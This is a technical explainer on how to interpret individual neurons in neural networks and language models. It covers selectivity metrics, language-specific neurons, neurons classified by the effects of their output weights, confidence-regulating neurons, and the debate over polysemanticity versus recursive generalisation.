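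In the first layer of a six-layer network trained on clothing, the combined classifier was more accurate than the other two. In the later layers, all three were almost equally accurate, and they matched or slightly exceeded the network's own accuracy. Which neurons fired in those layers was enough to identify the class, and how strongly they fired added almost no information. The on-off classifier did much worse in layers with few neurons.

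A neuron's response can therefore be both graded and on-off, and the useful signal may change with depth. The comparison slightly favours the continuous classifier, which could also use negative pre-activations that ReLU sets to zero before the next layer. The on-off classifier still came close to the continuous one in the deeper layers when the researchers used a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity and counted any activation above 0.5 as "on", so the result doesn't depend on ReLU's sharp corner. But these were small networks that sorted images into ten classes, and a language model may depend more on an activation's exact strength.

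### Different concepts at different strengths

How strongly a neuron activates can also carry information about more than one concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* plotted the distribution of each neuron's activations on texts with known labels, such as news stories about sport, business, world affairs or technology, with a separate distribution for each topic. Most distributions were close to a bell curve, and in many of the neurons that responded most strongly, the curves for different topics had different centres. In Llama-3.2-3B, a story about computer chips produced a typical activation of neuron 1525. Stories near the top of the neuron's technology range mixed technology with business, while those near the bottom mixed it with sport or world affairs.

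The activations of such a unit may not form separate peaks. Two equally common bell curves of the same width merge into a single hump if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. An analyst who plotted all the activations together could see one broad hump and miss the separate topics, so the labels are essential.

To test whether the ranges mattered, the researchers defined each topic's range in a unit as the topic's mean activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. They tried two methods: setting a unit to zero only when its activation fell within the target topic's range, and setting it to zero every time. They did this to half of the units in the second-to-last layer of a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news. Both methods cut accuracy on the target topic by about 85 percentage points or more. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 15.5 points when they removed whole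 units and by 6.3 when they removed only the range. If the topics had shared ranges, both methods would have reduced accuracy on the other topics by nearly the same amount, so the ranges separate the topics to some extent.

The separation is much weaker in Llama, where removing only the range still cut accuracy on the other news topics by 48 points, compared with 66 points for removing whole units. The study's overlap measurements explain this. For BERT on encyclopedia categories, 86% of comparisons between two categories had an overlap below 25%. For Llama on emotions, only 4% did, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. The claim that concepts occupy ranges with little overlap therefore fits BERT far better than Llama.

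The study also examines coordinates of a whole transformer layer's output vector rather than MLP neurons. Each coordinate sums contributions from many components, and such sums often have bell-shaped distributions. An MLP neuron that is inactive on most tokens will have a very different distribution, so the study is weak evidence about the shapes of MLP neurons' responses.

### Selectivity and separation

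Researchers often want a single number for how well a neuron distinguishes one class of input from the rest. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. With ReLU, the index ranges from 0, when the two averages are equal, to 1, when the neuron responds to only one class. The index can be low for a neuron that carries a little information about every class.

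The formula's result can fall outside the 0-to-1 scale when averages are negative. For example, averages of 0.05 and −0.04 give 0.09/0.01 = 9. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this by using absolute values in the denominator, and adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. It also compares the top class with the average over all classes, including the top one, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original index.

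Another common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen input from the class activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen input from outside it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the activation doesn't help to tell the two groups apart, while 1 or 0 means that it separates them perfectly. The two measures can give opposite verdicts, as these invented neurons show:

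| Neuron | Activation on French | Activation on other text | Selectivity index | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 11 | Always 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 on 5% of tokens, otherwise 0 | Always 0 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

Neuron A has almost no selectivity for French according to the selectivity index, while neuron B is perfectly selective. AUC reverses this ranking, with A separating French tokens from others perfectly and B barely doing better than chance. Both results are correct, because A is always on and its activation changes only slightly on French, while B fires only on French tokens and is silent on most of them.

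A score that differs reliably from chance doesn't prove that a neuron acquired a function during training. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated brain circuits with random connections and used AUC to test whether each cell distinguished between two choices. Depending on the network, 14% to 82% of cells showed a statistically significant difference. The effects were small, with an average AUC only 0.04 away from 0.5, so reporting effect sizes is better than counting significant neurons.

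A highly selective unit isn't necessarily important either. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, calculated the index for every unit in three small image classifiers. The units most selective for a class were not always the most active on it, and neither selectivity nor activity was enough to predict how much accuracy would fall when they removed a unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes mixed results from similar experiments, including one on language in which removing selective units did more damage than removing less selective ones.

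Removing a unit from a trained network shows whether that network relies on it, but not whether the network had to develop selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) examined the second question. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* concludes from the evidence that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it can make them worse.

### Language neurons and negative averages

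The choice of measure has had practical consequences in the search for language neurons, which respond to one language or a few. The standard method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. For each language, they measured how often a neuron's value was above zero on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They divided each of these firing rates by their sum, so that the results q₁, q₂, … added up to 1, and calculated the entropy

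LAPE = −(q₁·ln q₁ + q₂·ln q₂ + …).

A low score means that one or two languages account for most of the firing. With seven languages, a neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in every other language scores 0.47. A neuron that fires equally often in all seven scores the maximum, ln 7, or about 1.95. Tang and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores if they also fired often enough in at least one language. For LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron had to fire on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens.

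Setting a language's neurons to zero mainly harmed that language. GPT-4 rated LLaMA-2 70B's French answers 4.19 out of 10 before the intervention and 2.50 after it, while removing random neurons left the score at 4.22. LAPE is still in use, for example in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) points out that its results depend heavily on the thresholds. The results also vary between models. Tang and colleagues found most language neurons near the beginning and end of LLaMA-2, whereas Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, who applied LAPE to 21 languages in *Language Arithmetics* (2025), found them mainly in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B.

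LLaMA-2 70B had about 5,000 to 6,000 neurons for each of six other languages but only 836 for English, the main language of its training data. Tang and colleagues guessed that a dominant language needs fewer dedicated neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence for another explanation, that LAPE misses many English neurons because it counts only positive values.

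For each pair of languages, the newer method compares the neuron's full distributions of values and calculates the area they share, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. It then divides the languages into the two groups that overlap least. If the smaller group contains a single language and the overlap is low enough, the neuron counts as specific to that language. This method can identify a neuron that fires equally often in every language but much more strongly in one. LAPE would give that neuron the maximum score.

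The researchers applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average on English text. For the other six languages, the share was never above 9%. The averages are taken over the output of the SiLU gate alone, so a negative average means that the gate is mostly closed and doesn't refer to the neuron's negative pole.

To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced each one's gate output with its average on the other languages. They call this mean-patching. They measured the damage as the increase in the model's average prediction error per token, and compared it with the damage from setting the same values to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results on English Wikipedia text were:

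| English neurons chosen by | Number | Increase in error after zeroing | Increase in error after mean-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Comparing distributions | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |

An increase of 1.466 multiplies perplexity by more than four. The method selects neurons whose values differ greatly between languages, so mean-patching changes those values a lot, and a large change to any neuron might do similar damage. As a control, the researchers changed the values of the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers by an equivalent amount, and the error on English rose by only 0.010. Mean-patching the English neurons also lowered accuracy on English school mathematics problems by 12 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the neurons LAPE chose.

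Many of these neurons seem to detect text that isn't English, which is a simpler description than the researchers' conclusion that they encode English partly through negative values. On average, the 188 neurons had a gate output of 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. Zeroing them has little effect on English text because they are already close to zero there, while mean-patching switches them on when they should be off. LAPE misses such a neuron because it fires in most of the languages. A neuron with a firing rate of 5% in English and 60% in each of the other six languages would score 1.84, close to the maximum.

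An experiment on changing the output language fits this description. The researchers mean-patched English neurons while setting another language's neurons to their usual values for that language. The model's outputs were in the intended language 75% of the time when they used the English neurons with negative averages, 15% with positive averages, and 1% with the LAPE neurons. For switches into English, neurons with positive averages worked better than those with negative averages, with success rates of 96% and 71%.

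The newer method is weaker on Chinese. It found only 27 neurons specific to Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, and patching them did almost no damage, whereas LAPE found 715 that had a larger effect when patched. Most of the neurons that the newer method linked to Chinese belonged to groups of languages, usually Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters. Patching the neurons for that pair increased the error by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

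Most of these results concern the gate alone, but later layers receive the product of both values. When the researchers selected neurons by that product instead, LAPE became much worse at finding neurons whose patching harmed one language but not the others. LAPE's ratio of intended to unintended damage fell by 74–80%, compared with 29–37% for the newer method. Averaged over all neurons, the product is positive about half the time in every layer, so counting positive values gives little information about the language.

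## Classifying neurons by what they write

Two neurons can fire on the same kind of text and have opposite effects. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that raise the probability of years such as "1970" and others that lower it. The neurons that lower it fire far more often when the next token is a year. From the firing alone, an analyst might label both kinds "a year comes next" and assume that both help to predict it. A full description of a neuron also has to cover its output, which depends on its write vector.

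### The MLP layer as a memory

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compared an MLP layer to a memory made of key-value pairs. The read vector is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and the write vector is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia.

In a study of the read vectors, graduate students examined ten neurons from each layer, looking at the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most strongly. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, the fragments often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In higher layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television programmes. The study did not compare the neurons with random directions, for which annotators can also find patterns,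 so the fragments alone are weak evidence about what the neurons detect.

The researchers then took the token that each write vector promotes most and checked whether it was the next word in the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. In the layers above, the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance in a vocabulary of almost 270,000 words. One of the clearest cases is a neuron in layer 15 that promotes "part". Of the 50 texts that activate it most, 92% continue with that word, as in "owing in large part".

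A single write vector is usually one of many influences on the prediction and rarely determines it. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any one neuron. Geva and colleagues suggest that the match is poor in early layers because these layers may represent words differently from the output. Early neurons may also write mainly for later layers to use.

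### Translating a write vector into words

The usual way to interpret a write vector is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector of output weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one effect per token. For example, if the write vector is (0.5, −1, 0), token A's vector is (2, 0, 1) and token B's is (1, 1, 0), the effects are 1 on A and −0.5 on B. If the activation is 2, the neuron adds 2 to A's logit and subtracts 1 from B's. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the logit, so the odds of A against B rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. This calculation ignores the rescaling before the unembedding matrix. The simplest kind of lens applies the same multiplication to the state of a whole layer instead of a single neuron's write vector.

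*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether these lists make sense to people. Annotators looked for concepts among the 30 tokens that each write vector favoured most. In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55% and 23%. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". When the researchers translated the output of a whole MLP layer in GPT-2 and set aside function words and punctuation, only 12% of the tokens fitted a concept, so it helps to separate the output into neurons. Giving more weight to just ten write vectors made GPT-2's output almost 50% less toxic, which shows that the vectors also influence the text as expected. Later work, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly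 as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still builds on the comparison with a memory.

The 2022 study concluded that MLP layers mainly promote tokens and rarely eliminate them. When a token lost its place as GPT-2's leading candidate, the ten neurons with the largest outputs in that layer had barely changed its score on average. The token fell behind because those neurons had promoted its competitors. Later results showed that this account is incomplete for layers near the end of the network.

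### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons by the shape of the distribution of their effects over the vocabulary. They used variance, skewness and kurtosis, which also describe the distribution of a neuron's activations. The table applies these measures to three invented neurons in a model with 50,000 tokens:

| Type | Effect on the tokens | Variance | Skewness | Kurtosis |
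|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on 350 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.007 | 11.8 | 141 |
| Suppression | −1 on 350 tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.007 | −11.8 | 141 |
| Partition | +1 on half the tokens, −1 on the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A prediction neuron promotes a small, related set of tokens and leaves most others almost unchanged. In GPT-2 Medium, one such neuron promotes whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, most of which are likely to be years. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small, related set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two. For example, one promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses those that don't, which helps determine whether the next token starts a new word.

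Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the network, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was nearly the same in five copies of GPT-2 Medium and in five models of another family, Pythia, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model first produces candidate tokens and then sharpens or corrects the distribution. On this view, a neuron that suppresses years fires when a year is plausible but not certain. Several neurons often affect the same tokens, and their separate errors may partly cancel out.

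The names assume that activations are positive. This is a reasonable simplification for GPT-2, whose GELU neurons never go far below zero. But a gated neuron's effects all reverse when its activation is negative, so a neuron that promotes years when its activation has one sign suppresses them when it has the other. For gated neurons, the sign of the skewness is therefore partly a convention, like the sign of the activation.

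The list of effects also covers only the neuron's direct influence on the output, so it does not show how the neuron acts through later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 Medium that acts on an attention head in layer 5. Heads often attend mostly to the token that marks the start of the text. This token typically contributes very little to a head's output, so a head that attends only to it is almost switched off. When the neuron fires, the layer 5 head attends more to the start token and the head's output shrinks.

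### Universal neurons

A classification is more useful if the same kinds of neuron appear in models trained independently. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of a model that differed only in their random initial weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens, and averaged the four correlations. They then repeated the search among random mixtures of neurons to see how high a correlation could arise without a real counterpart. They called a neuron universal if its average exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

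By this definition, 1.23% of neurons were universal in GPT-2 Medium, 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than GPT-2 Small and its percentage of universal neurons is less than a third as high.

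Universal neurons tend to have large weights. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons are probably useful to the model. In the later layers, almost all of them are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons appear early in training, increase in number and mostly remain universal, especially in the later layers. Ablating them changed the model's predictions (measured by KL divergence) more than ablating other neurons did. Their large weights may explain some of this difference, because removing a larger output changes the residual stream more.

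The definition is based only on when neurons fire, so two counterparts could in principle write different things. Every copy of the model shows the shift from prediction to suppression near the output, although very few individual neurons recur across copies. The roles therefore seem more stable than the neurons that perform them.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

A neuron can also make the model more or less confident while barely favouring any token. In the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues noticed a neuron with some of the largest weights in the model but the smallest variance in its effects on tokens. A last-layer neuron can influence only the logits, so this neuron's large output seemed to have no purpose. They proposed that it works through the final layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates and divides by their standard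 deviation before the unembedding matrix converts the result into logits.

They called it an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the tokens. It works in four steps:

1. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores.
2. This raises the standard deviation of the stream's coordinates.
3. LayerNorm divides the whole stream by the larger number, including the part that the unembedding matrix does read.
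4. The logits move closer together, so the probabilities become more even, but the tokens keep nearly the same order.

For example, suppose the final stream is (2, −2, 0, 0). Token A's vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), and token B's is the opposite. The standard deviation is 1.41, the logits are 1.41 and −1.41, and A's probability is 94%. The neuron now adds (0, 0, 4, −4). Both tokens' vectors are zero in the last two coordinates, but the standard deviation rises to 3.16, so the logits shrink to 0.63 and −0.63 and A's probability falls to 78%.

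Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error, then repeated this with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

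The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and the model's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

The strongest such neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the error when the model is right, but prevents very large errors when the model is confident and wrong. They also gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact repetition, which made its predictions much more confident the second time. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation during the repetition, the entropy fell by up to 70%. Disabling attention heads that detect repeated text lowered the neuron's activation, so the neuron appears to respond to the repetition and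 limit the resulting confidence.

Some neurons lower the entropy instead. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found one that writes in nearly the opposite direction to their entropy neuron. They also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes made the model more confident, so the four steps may not describe everything that neuron does.

Stolfo and colleagues identified another kind, token-frequency neurons, which act on the logits directly. Each one raises or lowers every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens and a rare word makes up one in a million, the natural logarithms of their frequencies differ by 10.8. A neuron that adds 0.1 times the log frequency to each logit then raises the logit of "the" by 1.08 relative to the rare word's, which nearly triples the odds of "the" over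 the rare word. Overall frequencies are a reasonable basis for prediction when the context provides little information, and the model's predictions tend to be closer to them when its confidence is low.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M is a token-frequency neuron that suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. The neuron would be easy to mislabel from its write vector alone, which seems to push predictions away from those frequencies. The write vector also doesn't show the neuron's effect on confidence, which depends on what is already in the residual stream.

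### Strengthening and erasing

Comparing a neuron's write vector with its own read vector shows whether it strengthens or erases what it detects. The comparison uses the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the read vector (1, 0) and no bias, and the stream is (3, 2). The activation is 3, and the result depends on the write vector:

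| Write vector | Cosine | New stream | Effect on what the neuron read |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1 | (4.5, 2) | Strengthens it |
| (−0.5, 0) | −1 | (1.5, 2) | Halves it |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, 2) | Erases it |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | (3, 3.5) | Leaves it unchanged and adds something else |

The cosine ignores length, so it can't distinguish a neuron that weakens a signal from one that erases it.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found such neurons while looking for connections between layers in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. Write vectors usually aligned best with read vectors in their own layer, and often with that of the same neuron. Kearney had expected the best alignment to be with read vectors in the next few layers. Kearney called neurons whose own read and write vectors align "preserve" or "erase" neurons, depending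 on the sign of the alignment. Kearney suggests they exist because the residual stream has limited room, so a model needs to clear out information it no longer uses and protect the rest from interference.

Kearney then examined a few of these neurons in layer 1 of GPT-2. Removing an erase neuron made the MLP layer's output in the neuron's read direction track the original signal much more closely, while removing a preserve neuron made that relationship disappear or reverse. A single neuron can therefore visibly affect the signal it reads, at least in the layer where such neurons seemed most common.

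A gated neuron has two read vectors, so Gerstner and Schütze define six classes. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors is usually within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 is far more than chance would produce.

| Cosine of second read vector and write vector | Gate's read vector aligned with write vector, in either direction | Gate's read vector not aligned |
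|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens a signal only when a different signal opens the gate. Suppose the gate reads the second coordinate, the other read vector is (1, 0) and the write vector is (0.1, 0). If the stream is (2, 3), the activation is 5.7, and the first coordinate rises from 2 to 2.57. If the stream is (−2, 3), the first coordinate falls from −2 to −2.57, so the neuron also strengthens a negative signal. If the second coordinate is −5, the gate is almost shut and the first coordinate barely changes. The OLMo-7B neuron that promotes or suppresses "when" is a proportional change neuron, because its write vector aligns with the gate's read vector and the other read vector determines the sign.

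Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 gated models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote in a direction similar to one they read, and in layers 7 to 11 the share reached 50%. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, such neurons dominated the early-middle layers, while the typical cosine between read and write directions was negative in the last few layers. The researchers suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that the later ones remove information no longer needed for the next token. They had not yet tested this with ablations.

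Erasing isn't a late step in every model. In GPT-2, which isn't gated, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with very high firing rates had nearly opposite read and write vectors, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers.

Conditional neurons may be common because two read vectors can check for one concept more precisely than one can. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A gated neuron that reads both has a strong positive activation only when both coordinates are positive. One conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B uses this kind of double check to promote "well". It fires most strongly on "Oh", in a text that continues with "well".

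The class names describe the geometry of the weights and can be misleading about a neuron's practical effect. A conditional depletion neuron in the same model promotes "these" by depleting the evidence against it. It does this when "these" is missing from the stream but words such as "today" and "nowadays" are likely, probably because of the phrase "these days". A depletion neuron for "again" normally weakens that word, but reinforces it when the word is only weakly present, because the gate is then slightly negative. All six case studies come from the last layers, and the researchers chose neurons they expected to be easy to interpret.

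### From tokens to words and back

Tokenisers often split words at awkward places, and some neurons seem to compensate for this. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied models with a nonlinearity designed to make neurons easier to interpret. They found that many neurons in early layers joined tokens into meaningful units, which they called de-tokenisation. One neuron fired on "ing" when the previous token was "Trend", which marks the two tokens as a single word. Three others fired on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but not in English.

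Late neurons often did the reverse, called re-tokenisation. One in the last layer fires on "st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model to spell "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and promotes "app", for "nappies". The first neuron would look much like an early token detector for "st" if we saw only when it fires, but its write vector shows that it helps to produce a longer word. Neurons between the early and late groups had more abstract triggers, such as numbers that count people.

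The researchers describe these observations as preliminary, and they didn't compare them systematically with ordinary models. The effect of a neuron's output is easiest to confirm in a one-layer model, where the neuron has no later layer to influence. In one such model, a neuron fired on base64, which encodes data as random-looking letters and digits. Its write vector promoted text fragments with mixed upper and lower case and suppressed common English words, as expected of a base64 neuron.

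### Clancy's recognition, prescription and response niches

The classes so far come from measurements on trained models. In *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, Clancy (2023) asked whether a general rule could separate neurons that represent features from those with other roles. Clancy initially guessed that a feature neuron's output depends almost linearly on its inputs. This would be a poor test for ReLU neurons, because they are all exactly linear whenever they fire.

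In 2024 Clancy proposed a broader scheme based on the idea that parts of a network specialise in whatever improves its output. Early parts are easiest to describe by what they recognise in the input, and late parts by what they cause in the output. Clancy calls the transition between them the "signifier divide" and allows that it may be gradual. The scheme has three main niches, or ways for a part of the network to be useful, and a fourth for supporting functions. It applies to groups of neurons and parts of neurons as well as to whole ones. The last column below lists the measured neurons that fit each niche best:

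| Niche | Proposed function | Closest measured neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Represents something in the input | Token detectors and de-tokenising neurons |
| Prescription | Connects a recognised situation to a response | Neurons that detect a pattern and favour the word that follows it |
| Response | Represents part of the output | Prediction, suppression and re-tokenising neurons |
| Helper | Supports other parts without representing anything itself | Entropy, preserve and erase neurons |

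Clancy presented no data and left the predictions for others to test, partly because some of the necessary software didn't exist. The scheme agrees with the measured change from recognising tokens in early layers to promoting them in later ones, but researchers had reported that change by 2022, so the agreement doesn't count as a successful prediction. Some measured classes also fit the scheme badly. For example, an enrichment neuron that reads and writes "review" represents a word the model is already considering, which could count as either recognition or response. The divide between the two is harder to locate in a language model because the input and output share a vocabulary.

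Clancy also expects many recognition neurons to need several weak inputs at once, while a response neuron may fire on any one of several strong inputs that rarely occur together. Many different situations can call for the same response, so a response neuron could appear to react to unrelated things even though it always produces the same response.

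## Deciding whether a neuron has one job or several

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is probably the best-known polysemantic neuron, and language models seem to have similar ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An analyst who finds such a mixture has to decide whether the neuron has several jobs or a single job that a list of these inputs describes badly. For several years most researchers assumed that such neurons had several jobs and explained this by superposition. Since October 2026 some have disputed both that explanation and how common such neurons are.

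### How superposition would mix concepts

Sharing neurons allows a layer to represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer has four neurons and that each feature switches on two of them. Four neurons form six different pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron takes part in three. If cat faces use neurons 1 and 2 and car fronts use neurons 1 and 3, neuron 1 responds to both. A later neuron can still detect cats by computing

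ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1),

where n₁ and n₂ are the activations of the first two neurons. The result is 1 for a cat face and 0 for a car front. The scheme fails when some features appear together. If a car appears along with the feature that uses neurons 2 and 4, all four neurons are on and all six features seem to be present. But if each of these two features appears independently in 1% of images, they coincide in only 0.01%, so the error is rare.

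Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* when they trained small networks with a hidden ReLU layer. When features were common, each neuron tended to represent one feature. As the researchers made features rarer, more neurons represented several.

On this account, the grouping of concepts in a neuron is largely arbitrary. Cats and cars would share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, whether or not they look alike, and another training run might pair cats with something else. An analyst would learn little about how the network works from a list of what activates the neuron, and would first have to separate the concepts, usually with a dictionary of features.

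A mixed neuron does not prove superposition, because superposition also requires more features than dimensions, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents one feature as the activations (2, 1) and another as (1, 2). Both neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the layer has only two features in two dimensions. A later layer can recover the first feature exactly by computing (2n₁ − n₂)/3, which gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

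### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata, who worked on the original InceptionV1 studies and is now at the AI company Goodfire, proposed a different explanation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that a neuron starts with one concept and grows offshoots during training, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An analyst who saw only the finished neuron might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated, because the list may not include "diy", which connects them.

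If superposition explains why a neuron has several meanings, the second meaning can be anything that rarely interferes with the first, and a network with fewer neurons should contain more arbitrary mixtures. If recursive generalisation is the explanation, each new meaning should be close to an existing one, and a smaller network should have broader concepts instead.

Cammarata reports evidence from image networks for both of the latter predictions. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the neurons that were hardest to understand, and saw them expand to cover neighbouring concepts. He also trained an improved version at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. In small networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars.

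Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In an improved architecture with the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He thinks that architectural problems had overloaded the later layers of the original, and that weak tools for examining them made the neurons even harder to interpret.

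Cammarata also withdraws one of the original arguments for superposition. In 2019 he and his colleague Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores and recovers a feature this way. This removes an influential example, but it isn't evidence that no such circuit exists.

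Whether a neuron has one job or several depends largely on which concepts count as neighbouring, and people are good at finding connections. Annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment found patterns even in lists for random directions. A stricter test would ask raters to judge whether pairs of concepts are related, without telling them which pairs came from the same neuron and which from different neurons. If they judged same-neuron pairs related far more often, the connections would be unlikely to be imagined. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings one after another is also better evidence of a connection than finding one afterwards.

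Cammarata reports preliminary figures from an audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. The remaining 2–4% were not yet understood. The audit counted a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, so a neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two single-job poles. The figures also depend on how far into the weak activations the analyst looks and on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one job. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, but these samples were small.

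### Sparse firing, modes and descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion study with more systematic measurements. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test three reasons neurons might be unsuitable units of analysis. Individual neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might fire strongly on inputs too varied for any short description, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when they fire.

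The researchers first tested the effect of removing weak activations. Qwen3.6 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They did not change the shared expert, which processes every token. The loss, or average prediction error, rose by 2.9%.

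On any one token, most of the expert neurons contribute little. Different neurons are strong on different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of neurons are useless. It also can't show whether a neuron has one job or many, because superposition works only if features are rarely active. A neuron that served twenty unrelated features, each present on 0.1% of tokens, would fire on about 2% of tokens and appear very sparse. The test is evidence against the idea that the model's predictions depend on thousands of weak activations that no analyst could follow. However, an average over ordinary text may hide much larger damage to a rarely used ability.

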